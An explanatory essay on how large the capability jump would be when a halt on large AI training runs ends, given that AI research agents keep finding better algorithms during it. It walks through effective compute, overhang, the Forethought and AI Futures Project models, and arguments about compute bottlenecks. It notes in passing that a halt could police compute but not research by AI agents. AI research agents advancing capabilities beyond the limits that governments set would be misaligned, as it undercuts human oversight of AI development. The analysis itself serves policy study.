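# How large the capability jump would be when a halt on AI training ends after years of automated algorithm research

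## What a training halt stops, what it leaves running, and how the jump is measured

A training halt bans AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, or "compute". During training, a developer builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference, which means running the finished model, stays legal, and so do smaller training experiments.

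Suppose a halt lasts three years. Nobody trains a larger model in that time, but AI research agents (models that write code, launch experiments and interpret the results with little supervision) keep working on whatever compute the ban permits. They keep finding better algorithms, which are ways to train more capable models on the same chips. Developers cannot use these discoveries in a large training run until resumption, the date when large runs become legal again, and then they can use all of them at once. The jump is the difference in capability between the first large model trained after resumption and the best model that existed the day before resumption.

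The agents would probably be good at this work from the first day, because their skill at it is one reason for a halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) advises governments to act before developers build systems that can automate AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists enforced pauses at set capability levels among the possible responses to AI that improves AI. Developers have already made some progress towards such systems. According to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%. A halt that began now would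 freeze the size of training runs, but those agents would keep working.

In the regime that Barnett describes, governments prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They leave inference alone partly because it is much harder to police. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run a copy of it. Barnett also wants limits on research that raises general AI capabilities, and thinks some such limits are likely to be necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. Inspectors could track and interview the few human researchers at the frontier, but this would do much less to limit research by AI agents. It is therefore easy to imagine a halt that enforces its limit on compute but not its limit on research, which would allow a jump to build up.

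### Effective compute

Larger training runs and better algorithms both make a model more capable, and effective compute is usually used to measure both on one scale. It is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S, which is how much capability a unit of training compute yields. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, S starts at 1 and is the number of "effective" operations one real operation is worth. Setting S to 1 on the first day of a halt makes that day the baseline.

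Suppose the largest run before the halt used 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a chip's basic arithmetic steps). With S at 1, its effective compute is also 10²⁶. During the halt, agents find improvements that let a developer reach the old level of capability with a twentieth of the compute, so S rises to 20. A run of the same physical size would then yield 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If developers can also use five times as much hardware for the run, the total is 10²⁸. The jump is the effective compute of this first full-size run after the halt divided by that of the best model that existed just before the run. If the old frontier model is still the best, the jump is 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

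*GATE* defends the measure by arguing that few other quantities predict AI progress as well. The measure also has faults, some of them important here.

The measure's worst flaw is probably that it merges two kinds of progress. Some techniques reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. Others, such as a new model design, may make possible tasks that no earlier model could do, while perhaps only modestly reducing the compute needed for old ones. *GATE* combines both in S and acknowledges that this loses information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with AI research. If only the total quantity of research labour counts, then some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and hardly anyone believes that. The same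 hundredfold jump in S might mean either that a familiar kind of mind needs far less compute or that an unfamiliar kind has appeared.

The way researchers measure S is also ambiguous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for the same capability and progress that increases the capability reached with the same compute. Researchers can check the first during a halt by matching an old model's capability with a smaller training run. The jump depends on the second, at a level of capability that nobody has yet reached, so an estimate of S at that level is an extrapolation.

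Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that takes larger runs. For such an algorithm, S has a different value at each run size. Agents confined to small experiments would measure S at the low end of its range, while the first run after resumption would be at the high end.

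The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network at each step. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary transformers.

Effective compute also leaves out data, which could run short, and it treats all operations as interchangeable. *GATE* cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, however much hardware a developer owns. A system's usefulness also depends on inference compute. *GATE* estimates that ten to a hundred times more inference can substitute for about ten times more training, up to a point. Since inference stays legal during the halt, models trained before it could come to perform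 noticeably better while it lasts.

### Three kinds of halt

The jump is measured as a ratio to the best existing model, and which model that is depends on what developers were allowed to train during the halt.

The strictest version bans all new training, including small experiments. Agents can still work on theory, more efficient inference and the software around existing models, but they would presumably discover less because they cannot train anything to test a new method. Any training improvements they did find would go unused until the halt ended, and the frontier model from before the halt would remain the best until then.

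A second version sets a ceiling far below the old frontier, say at a hundredth of it, which lets agents test ideas by training small models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an enforcement method that would have roughly this effect. It restricts the connections between groups of, for instance, 128 chips, so that each group can serve users but cannot join the others in a large run. *GATE* gives a figure of 3 × 10²² FLOP a year for one Nvidia H100 chip, so a group of 128 running continuously could put about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year into a single experiment. With a ceiling at one hundredth, new models start out much weaker than the old frontier model, but they improve as S rises and match it once S reaches 100.

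The third version limits training runs to the size of the largest ones before the halt. Developers may repeat runs of that size as often as they like, using new algorithms as they arrive, so the best available model keeps improving throughout the halt.

Write F for the physical compute of the old frontier run, L for the legal limit and P for the first full-size run after resumption. Then

jump = (P × S) / (the larger of F and L × S)

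provided that developers train a fresh model at the limit shortly before resumption and that S is the same at every size of run. With F at 10²⁶ and P at five times that, the three halts compare as follows.

| Halt | Best model just before resumption | Jump if S reaches 20 | Jump if S reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | The old frontier model | 100 | 5,000 |
| Ceiling at 1/100 of the old frontier | The old frontier model until S passes 100, then a new small-run model | 100 | 500 |
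| Ceiling at the old frontier | A new model with all the latest algorithms | 5 | 5 |

Measured from the start of the halt, the total gain is the same in every row. Under the third halt, most of it arrives gradually during the halt, and only the gain from the extra hardware is left for the end. The table gives all three halts the same S to isolate this effect, but in practice S would differ because each ceiling allows different experiments. Scale-dependent improvements would raise the 500, because models trained under a low ceiling would benefit less from them than the full-size run would.

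A regulator could also lower the ceiling. Barnett points out that governments have to do this once better algorithms bring dangerous models within reach of legal runs. If a government lowered the ceiling to match S exactly, no new model would pass the old frontier, but the jump would again include all of S.

### Stored algorithms and stored hardware

"Overhang" is the common word for unused capacity that builds up and that developers can apply when a halt ends. People use it loosely. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that friends of the author gave several different answers when asked what the term meant, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written in 2023, says more exactly that there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if the rules let them, especially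 by scaling up training compute.

Most of the older discussion is about hardware. The essay *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the standard worry with a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than anyone could before. In the worked example above, this hardware overhang is the factor of five, and the factor of 20 is an algorithm overhang. According to *GATE*, software gains raise the value of every chip already installed, whereas hardware gains apply only to new chips, which someone has to buy and connect. Even a developer with few new chips could therefore use every algorithm stored up during the halt on its old ones.

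In 2023, AI Impacts doubted that developers barred from larger training runs would make up for it with better algorithms, because research staff do not switch easily from one kind of work to another, and a developer that could have found better algorithms already had every reason to do so. AI agents weaken the argument about staff, since a developer can add research labour by running more copies, but developers still need experiment compute, the compute used to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that a limit on compute may slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate new methods.

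The inputs stored up during a halt might not all work immediately when it ends. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* counts supporting infrastructure as a third input beside hardware and algorithms, and expects capabilities after a pause to be lower than they would have been without one. AI Impacts adds that practice matters, since a team would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. The ratio in the table is therefore closer to what the stored inputs would allow than to a forecast of what a team would achieve on its first attempt.

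### How software efficiency grows during the halt

The size of the algorithm overhang depends on how far S climbs before resumption. A short equation covers the main possibilities:

S′/S = g · S^φ

S′ is the change in S per year, so the left side is the growth rate of software efficiency. On the first day S is 1, so the growth rate is g, which already includes any research speed-up (how many times faster algorithms improve with agents than with human researchers alone). After that, each tenfold rise in S multiplies the growth rate by 10^φ, where φ (phi) is the feedback exponent.

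If φ is −0.3, the pace halves with every tenfold gain in S, so S keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is zero, the pace never changes and S grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If φ is +0.3, the pace doubles with every tenfold gain, and each doubling of S takes less time than the one before.

Two opposing effects determine φ. Chan and colleagues start from a formula that economists use for innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is the quality of the software, which corresponds to S, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, given that researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. With a fixed workforce, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, and φ equals −β. If agents do all the research and better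 software supplies proportionally more of them, then E = kA for some constant k, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and φ equals λ − β. In that case φ is positive if the growing workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues call this proportionality assumption potentially questionable where the gains take the form of more capable agents rather than more agents.

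(The letters vary from paper to paper. Ord writes dA/dt = kA^r, where r is 1 + φ. *GATE* gives its φ the opposite sign and keeps research spending in a separate term. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) φ leaves out the contribution of labour, and when compute is the bottleneck the dividing line for explosive growth is 1.)

The type of halt affects φ as well as the denominator of the jump. Under a ban on all training, developers can make agents cheaper to run but cannot replace the underlying models with better ones. Tadepalli models research as a set of required tasks, only some of which AI can do. If that share stops rising, cheaper agents help for a while, but then the tasks left to humans limit progress and growth slows. A ceiling at the old frontier lets developers train better research agents during the halt, which leaves more room for φ to be positive.

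For any φ above zero, the equation implies that S becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this and takes it as a sign that the equation stops applying at some earlier point. One reason is that each loop from better agents to better algorithms and back to better agents takes time. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, growth can be extremely fast but cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Software efficiency may also have a maximum. *GATE* allows for one by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the maximum that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. With a maximum of a million, growth at S = 1,000 would be half as fast as under the simple equation.

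## The case for a very large jump: research agents whose gains compound

The argument for a very large jump depends on φ, the exponent that determines whether progress speeds up further progress. If better AI software also gives developers better research agents, φ may be above zero, and each year of a halt would then multiply S by more than the year before.

The most detailed version of this argument is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It estimates the size of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The paper is not about halts, but its model is a natural starting point because constant hardware is close to the conditions of a halt.

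### The loop step by step

Forethought starts its simulation when a developer acquires agents that can do all of AI research. It supposes that the developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Such numbers are possible because the compute that trains a frontier model today can afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, according to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). A halt on training would free this compute to run research agents.

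The agents search for better algorithms. When they find one, the developer uses it to train more capable agents or to run more of them, and this stronger workforce searches for the next improvement. In symbols, leaving out some constants:

S′ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = d · S

R is research input, which combines the agents' labour L with experiment compute C. The exponents λ (for duplicated effort) and β (for ideas getting harder to find) mean the same as before, and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The third line makes labour proportional to the quality of the software, so better software increases the research input that improves it further.

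Forethought holds C constant, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β), and φ equals λα − β. This is lower than the λ − β of the simpler formula, which left out experiments. (Whether extra labour can make up for missing experiment compute as smoothly as the second line implies is the main objection to the whole case.)

Most of the literature discusses r, the returns to research, rather than φ. Each time total research effort to date doubles, software doubles r times. In this model r = λα/β, so φ = β(r − 1), and φ is above zero exactly when r is above 1. Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2 and a φ of 0.05.

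Forethought measures software in worker-equivalents, so software has doubled when the agents do as much for research as twice as many copies of the old agents would have done. It counts one doubling of training efficiency as about two of these doublings, reasoning that a more capable researcher is worth more than a second copy of the old one. S here measures training efficiency, so the median φ for S is twice as large, about 0.1. Even then, a tenfold gain in S would speed up research by only about a quarter.

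### Where the three parameters come from

The parameters that matter most are the initial speed-up, r, and the distance to the physical limits of software.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves on the day the agents take over the research. Five AI researchers in a survey guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a mean of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 times faster for software alone. When the survey asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and more small-scale experiments, the answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Putting the 900-fold increase in labour through the equations above gives a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker agents would already have found some of the easy improvements.

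The estimate of r starts from one measurement, which Forethought then adjusts five times.

| Starting point or adjustment | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data on the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training gives more capable agents as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model) add further gains | 4 |
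| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the 1.4 comes directly from a record of research effort and results, and that record concerns image recognition rather than language models. The adjustments range from rough comparisons with data to guesses, and they are large enough that r could easily have ended up below 1, so Forethought uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that give some independent support for a value above 1, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

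The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three. Forethought supposes that the first fully automated researchers take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, whereas a human uses perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. That suggests AI training could become four orders of magnitude more efficient, or two to six given the uncertainty, before it matches human learning.

Human learning is probably far from optimal too. People see little data for the size of their brains, they spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and the brain evolved under physical constraints that software can escape. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these inefficiencies, which brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11. For comparison, the largest historical gain it could find was 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

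The limit matters long before software reaches it, because r falls steadily along the way. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after software has improved by a little under two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on.

### How much progress the model yields

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. It found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months were about 40% and 10%.

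A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace from hardware and software combined, which Forethought puts at a tenfold rise in effective compute. Software has supplied about half of that progress, so agents with fixed hardware would need to produce six years' worth of software progress to match three years of total progress. In terms of S, three years is a factor of 1,000 and ten years is a factor of ten billion. GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT were three years apart, as were the first ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

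The 60% figure depends less on compounding than the word "explosion" suggests. At a constant eightfold speed with no feedback, one year brings eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of total progress, and S reaches about 10,000. With every parameter at its median, the equations give almost exactly the same result for the first year, because the early acceleration and later slowdown cancel out. A sceptic about r therefore still has to explain why the initial speed-up would be small or fade quickly.

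The ten-year result, by contrast, requires software limits to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns to stay favourable until software is close to those limits. Forethought considers that combination plausible but unlikely. It describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and asks readers not to trust the exact numbers.

One variant lets the speed-up build over five years as agents improve, instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%. Forethought attributes this to the more optimistic returns and limits it assumed for the earlier starting point.

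### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

A second group of forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), tried to predict how the research speed-up would grow as agents pass particular milestones. Their *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes no increase in training compute and takes as given that the first milestone arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it unaided, then shortens that time to account for the speed-up from the agents available along the way.

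| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
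| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best human at every mental task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

By the median estimates, more than a century of human research would take thirteen months in total. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. The larger speed-ups come from agents that are better at research, and those agents come from training new models.

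In December 2025 the same forecasters replaced this work with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later. About two of those years came from lower estimates of how much agents would help before that milestone. The old timelines model mistakenly implied that if agents permanently doubled the rate of research, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast, as though ideas never became harder to find. The new model corrected this and added experiment compute as an input.

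The AI Futures Project also now bases the feedback loop on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new median case, if better taste is the only source of gains, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a φ somewhat below zero. But the doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the original forecast.

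Revisions since then have mostly changed the dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its forecast for the "Automated Coder", when a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because AI agents were completing longer coding tasks sooner than the two forecasters had expected.

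*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. It added two methods of estimating when the milestone will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on developers' revenue. Both gave dates close to the old method's. It also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run behind the leading model, which is the change in this update most relevant to a halt. A better algorithm doesn't improve the research agents until someone trains a model with it, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group now expects capable agents earlier than it did at the end of 2025, but expects their gains to compound more weakly than it did in *AI 2027*.

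### What changes when the agents cannot be retrained

In all these models, developers can train new agents as the software improves. In Forethought's equations, this assumption is the line L = dS. Forethought also tested a variant in which retraining takes time and developers use part of each software gain to speed up training, and the results hardly changed. During a strict halt, though, developers can't retrain agents until the halt ends.

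The agents' weights, the numbers that training sets, then stay as they were on the first day of the halt. Developers can still run the old model with less compute by storing its weights at lower precision, pruning parts of it or reusing earlier calculations. They can also write better scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of improvements of this general kind, including fine-tuning and prompting, in which a single improvement often raised performance in particular domains as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. If the rules permit small training runs, developers can also train small models to imitate the large one on routine work.

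The loop loses the more capable agents that each new training run would have produced, and this is probably the larger part of the loss. Eth and Davidson contrast GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made GPT-3.5 cheaper and faster to run, with GPT-4, which could do more, and they judge new abilities much more important than efficiency alone. Forethought also suspects that scaffolding and similar techniques run into steep diminishing returns if the underlying model never changes.

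The effect on φ can be worked out from Forethought's own median values. Let κ (kappa) be the number of times the agents' total research labour doubles for each doubling of S. With free retraining κ is 2, as explained above, and in general

φ = 0.3κ − 0.5

The 0.3 is λα, and the 0.5 is β converted to units of training efficiency. The table shows how φ changes as κ falls and gives the value of S after one year if research starts at eight times its recent speed.

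| How much the agents benefit from software progress | κ | φ | S after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain them freely | 2 | +0.1 | about 10,000 |
| They become cheaper to run as fast as training becomes cheaper | 1 | −0.2 | about 185 |
| They become cheaper half as fast | 0.5 | −0.35 | about 60 |
| They do not improve at all | 0 | −0.5 | about 30 |

(The 10,000 allows for the fall in r as software approaches its limits. The other rows ignore it, since they do not get far enough for it to matter much.)

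Freezing the agents cuts the first year's gain by a factor of roughly 100 and makes progress slow down instead of accelerate. The remaining gain is still large if the eightfold start is right. A κ of 1 is also fairly high for a complete ban on training. Eth and Davidson expect the costs of training and running models to fall at similar rates, but many of the savings in running costs come from training smaller models, which a complete ban would prevent.

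The loop could still work. If κ is 1, φ is positive whenever Forethought's r is above 2. Forethought's distribution for r puts about a quarter of the probability above 2 and nearly 60% above 1. An appendix to the same work estimates r from running costs alone at 1 to 2, which would leave the loop intact. But that estimate omits the reductions Forethought made to its main estimate to account for static experiment compute and fixed hardware. With those reductions, the appendix's estimate would fall to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Perhaps they should apply only in part, because making an existing model cheaper to run takes fewer large experiments than inventing a new way to train one.

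A halt might also begin before agents can do every part of AI research. Tadepalli derives that total research output could then be at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff would produce alone. Here s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. He sets σ at 0.61, so agents that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, however cheap they become. If they can do nine tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold, though output might take a long time to reach it as agents get cheaper. At full automation there is no ceiling of this kind.

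In ordinary conditions, Tadepalli expects efficiency to be the weaker point more often than capability. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where each must exceed 1 for an explosion. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them. A ban on all training would stop almost all capability gains, except for any new tasks that better scaffolding made possible. The date of a halt therefore matters a good deal. If the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project are about right, the agents available during a halt that began in 2027 would probably do most of the coding but still depend on people for some of the judgement. If the halt began a few years later, the agents might not need people at all.

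The correction may be temporary if the halt still allows training runs below a low limit. With a limit at a hundredth of the old frontier, κ at 1 and an eightfold start, new models overtake the frozen ones after about ten months. Developers could then retrain their research agents within the limit, and φ could rise back towards Forethought's value, unless regulators kept lowering the limit to prevent this.

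A ceiling at the old frontier, by contrast, needs hardly any correction, but it leaves only a small jump for the end, however strong the loop is. A complete ban stores up everything the agents discover but makes them less able to make discoveries. The largest jump might well come from a low, fixed ceiling, which stores most of the gains and lets the loop start again once S has risen far enough.

When training resumes, the restriction on the agents is gone. The first full-size model can do research and help train its successor. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a similar danger in a different proposal, under which governments hold back new algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. It uses an estimate from the proposal's designers at the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold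 increase would make it 25 times faster. By the same rule, a fivefold increase in hardware during a training halt would make the loop run about three times as fast once developers could retrain their agents.

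## The case for a small jump: research held back by a lack of compute

Forethought's estimate of an eightfold start depends on a huge increase in research labour speeding up progress a good deal even on the same chips. Sceptics accept that agents would produce an enormous number of ideas, but doubt that this would help much, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes to a training method will work. Researchers find out by training models with and without each change, which takes compute. If developers already have more ideas than they can test, extra ideas would add little.

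*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A halt would therefore free little compute for research. If OpenAI had used that 10% for experiments instead, its compute for experiments would have grown by a ninth. A halt would also forbid the largest experiments.

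### A model in which only experiments count

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give this view a simple mathematical form. They ask how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that an AI system completes half the time. With T for training compute and C for experiment compute, their model is

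horizon = F(S × T)

S′ = a · C^λ · S^(1−β)

Effective compute determines the horizon through some function F. Software improves faster when developers run more experiments, and more slowly as ideas get harder to find. The model leaves out labour, which amounts to setting α, the weight of labour in Forethought's equations, to zero. A developer with a million agents would therefore improve its software no faster than one with a hundred human researchers and the same chips.

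If C grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of S settles at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and experiment compute have tended to grow together, so growth in the time horizon ends up proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On this basis, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied.

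A halt could be much harsher than that slowdown. Suppose experiment compute stops growing altogether. Dividing the equation for S′ by S then gives

S′/S = g · S^(−β)

so φ equals −β, which is below zero whenever ideas get harder to find. The growth rate eventually falls to zero, but it takes a long time to get there. After t years,

S = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently made training about 3.5 times more efficient each year, with a wide interval of roughly 2 to 37 times. The central estimate gives a g of 1.25. Forethought's median for β is 0.5 when S measures training efficiency, while Chan and colleagues' central estimates from three subfields of AI average 1.01.

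| Experiment compute | Gain in S, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | S after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | ×3.5 | ×3.5 | ×3.5 | 43 |
| Constant, β = 0.5 | ×2.6 | ×1.9 | ×1.6 | 8.3 |
| Constant, β = 1 | ×2.3 | ×1.6 | ×1.4 | 4.8 |

However, constant experiment compute is a strong assumption, because a limit on the size of runs doesn't limit how many runs developers can do. If developers keep buying chips to serve users and run more small experiments on some of them, C keeps growing, and in this model S keeps rising at its old rate. The slowdown in the table happens only if the stock of chips is fixed or the research depends on experiments larger than the law allows.

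### What fails if labour matters

Whitfill and colleagues tested only part of their model. They looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which developers had trained several sizes of model with the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the equation for the horizon but provides no evidence on whether labour affects S. They assume that it doesn't, and acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only acceleration.

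Recent data fit the assumption less well. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. In the model, this would require compute to have grown more than twice as fast as before. But Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the total stock of AI chips, no faster than training compute has grown since 2010. New training methods may explain the speedup, or AI may already be doing useful research, but faster growth in compute is probably not the cause.

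If labour does matter, agents speed up research as soon as they arrive, and φ rises from −β to κλα − β, where κ is again the number of times the agents' research labour doubles for each doubling of S. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.67 and find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%. But they assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, which is very different from a 900-fold increase at once.

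The weight also appears to be the wrong way round. Its source, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), assigns 0.67 to compute and so leaves 0.33 for labour, based on a guess at how much of OpenAI's research budget goes to compute. The difference hardly affects the result for slowly growing staff, but it matters a lot for agents. Before any allowance for duplicated work, 900 times the labour would raise total research input about 90-fold if the labour weight were two thirds, but about tenfold if it were one third.

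Ho and Whitfill conclude that a labour weight of one third would cut all their estimates of r, the returns to research, to below 1. Forethought used one half. If that weight drops to one third and Forethought's other medians stay the same, φ falls from +0.1 to −0.1, so progress would slow down even with agents that developers can retrain freely.

The estimates of r may be too high for a second reason. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which compute and research effort grew together. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have happened only because of the extra compute, and that progress would not continue during a halt that held compute fixed.

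### How far labour can replace compute

A fixed weight may still be too generous to the agents, because it implies that extra labour never stops helping. At one third, every tenfold increase in labour roughly doubles research input, without limit. Economists often use a more general formula, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labour L and experiment compute C, it is

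R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose that L, C and R all start at 1, and that compute stays at 1 while agents multiply labour.

| σ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (strong substitution) | 266 | No limit |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
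| 0.7 (weak substitution) | 4.5 | 5 |

When σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling. Near the ceiling, more agents add almost nothing, and S grows by the same rule as in the time-horizon model, with φ equal to −β. S grows faster than it would have without agents, but its growth slows in the same way because ideas get harder to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If developers responded by buying much more compute per researcher, that suggests one can easily replace the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which indicates strong substitution.

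They then measured compute by how many frontier experiments, meaning runs at the scale of the current largest model, a research budget would cover. As models grew, the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as firms tend to do with inputs they can't replace. On this measure σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra labour useless without more frontier experiments.

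The data cannot show which count is right. They consist of 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every developer in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The newer estimate is that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

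(Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 concerns substitution between research tasks, not between labour and compute. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, so his 49% chance of an explosion takes no account of this bottleneck.)

### Why the acceleration might end after a factor of ten

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of the sceptical argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They observe that, among the fields of software they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though it cannot show how much they matter.

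Since nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, Erdil and Matthew Barnett looked at estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that this value is low enough to make a software-only acceleration stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

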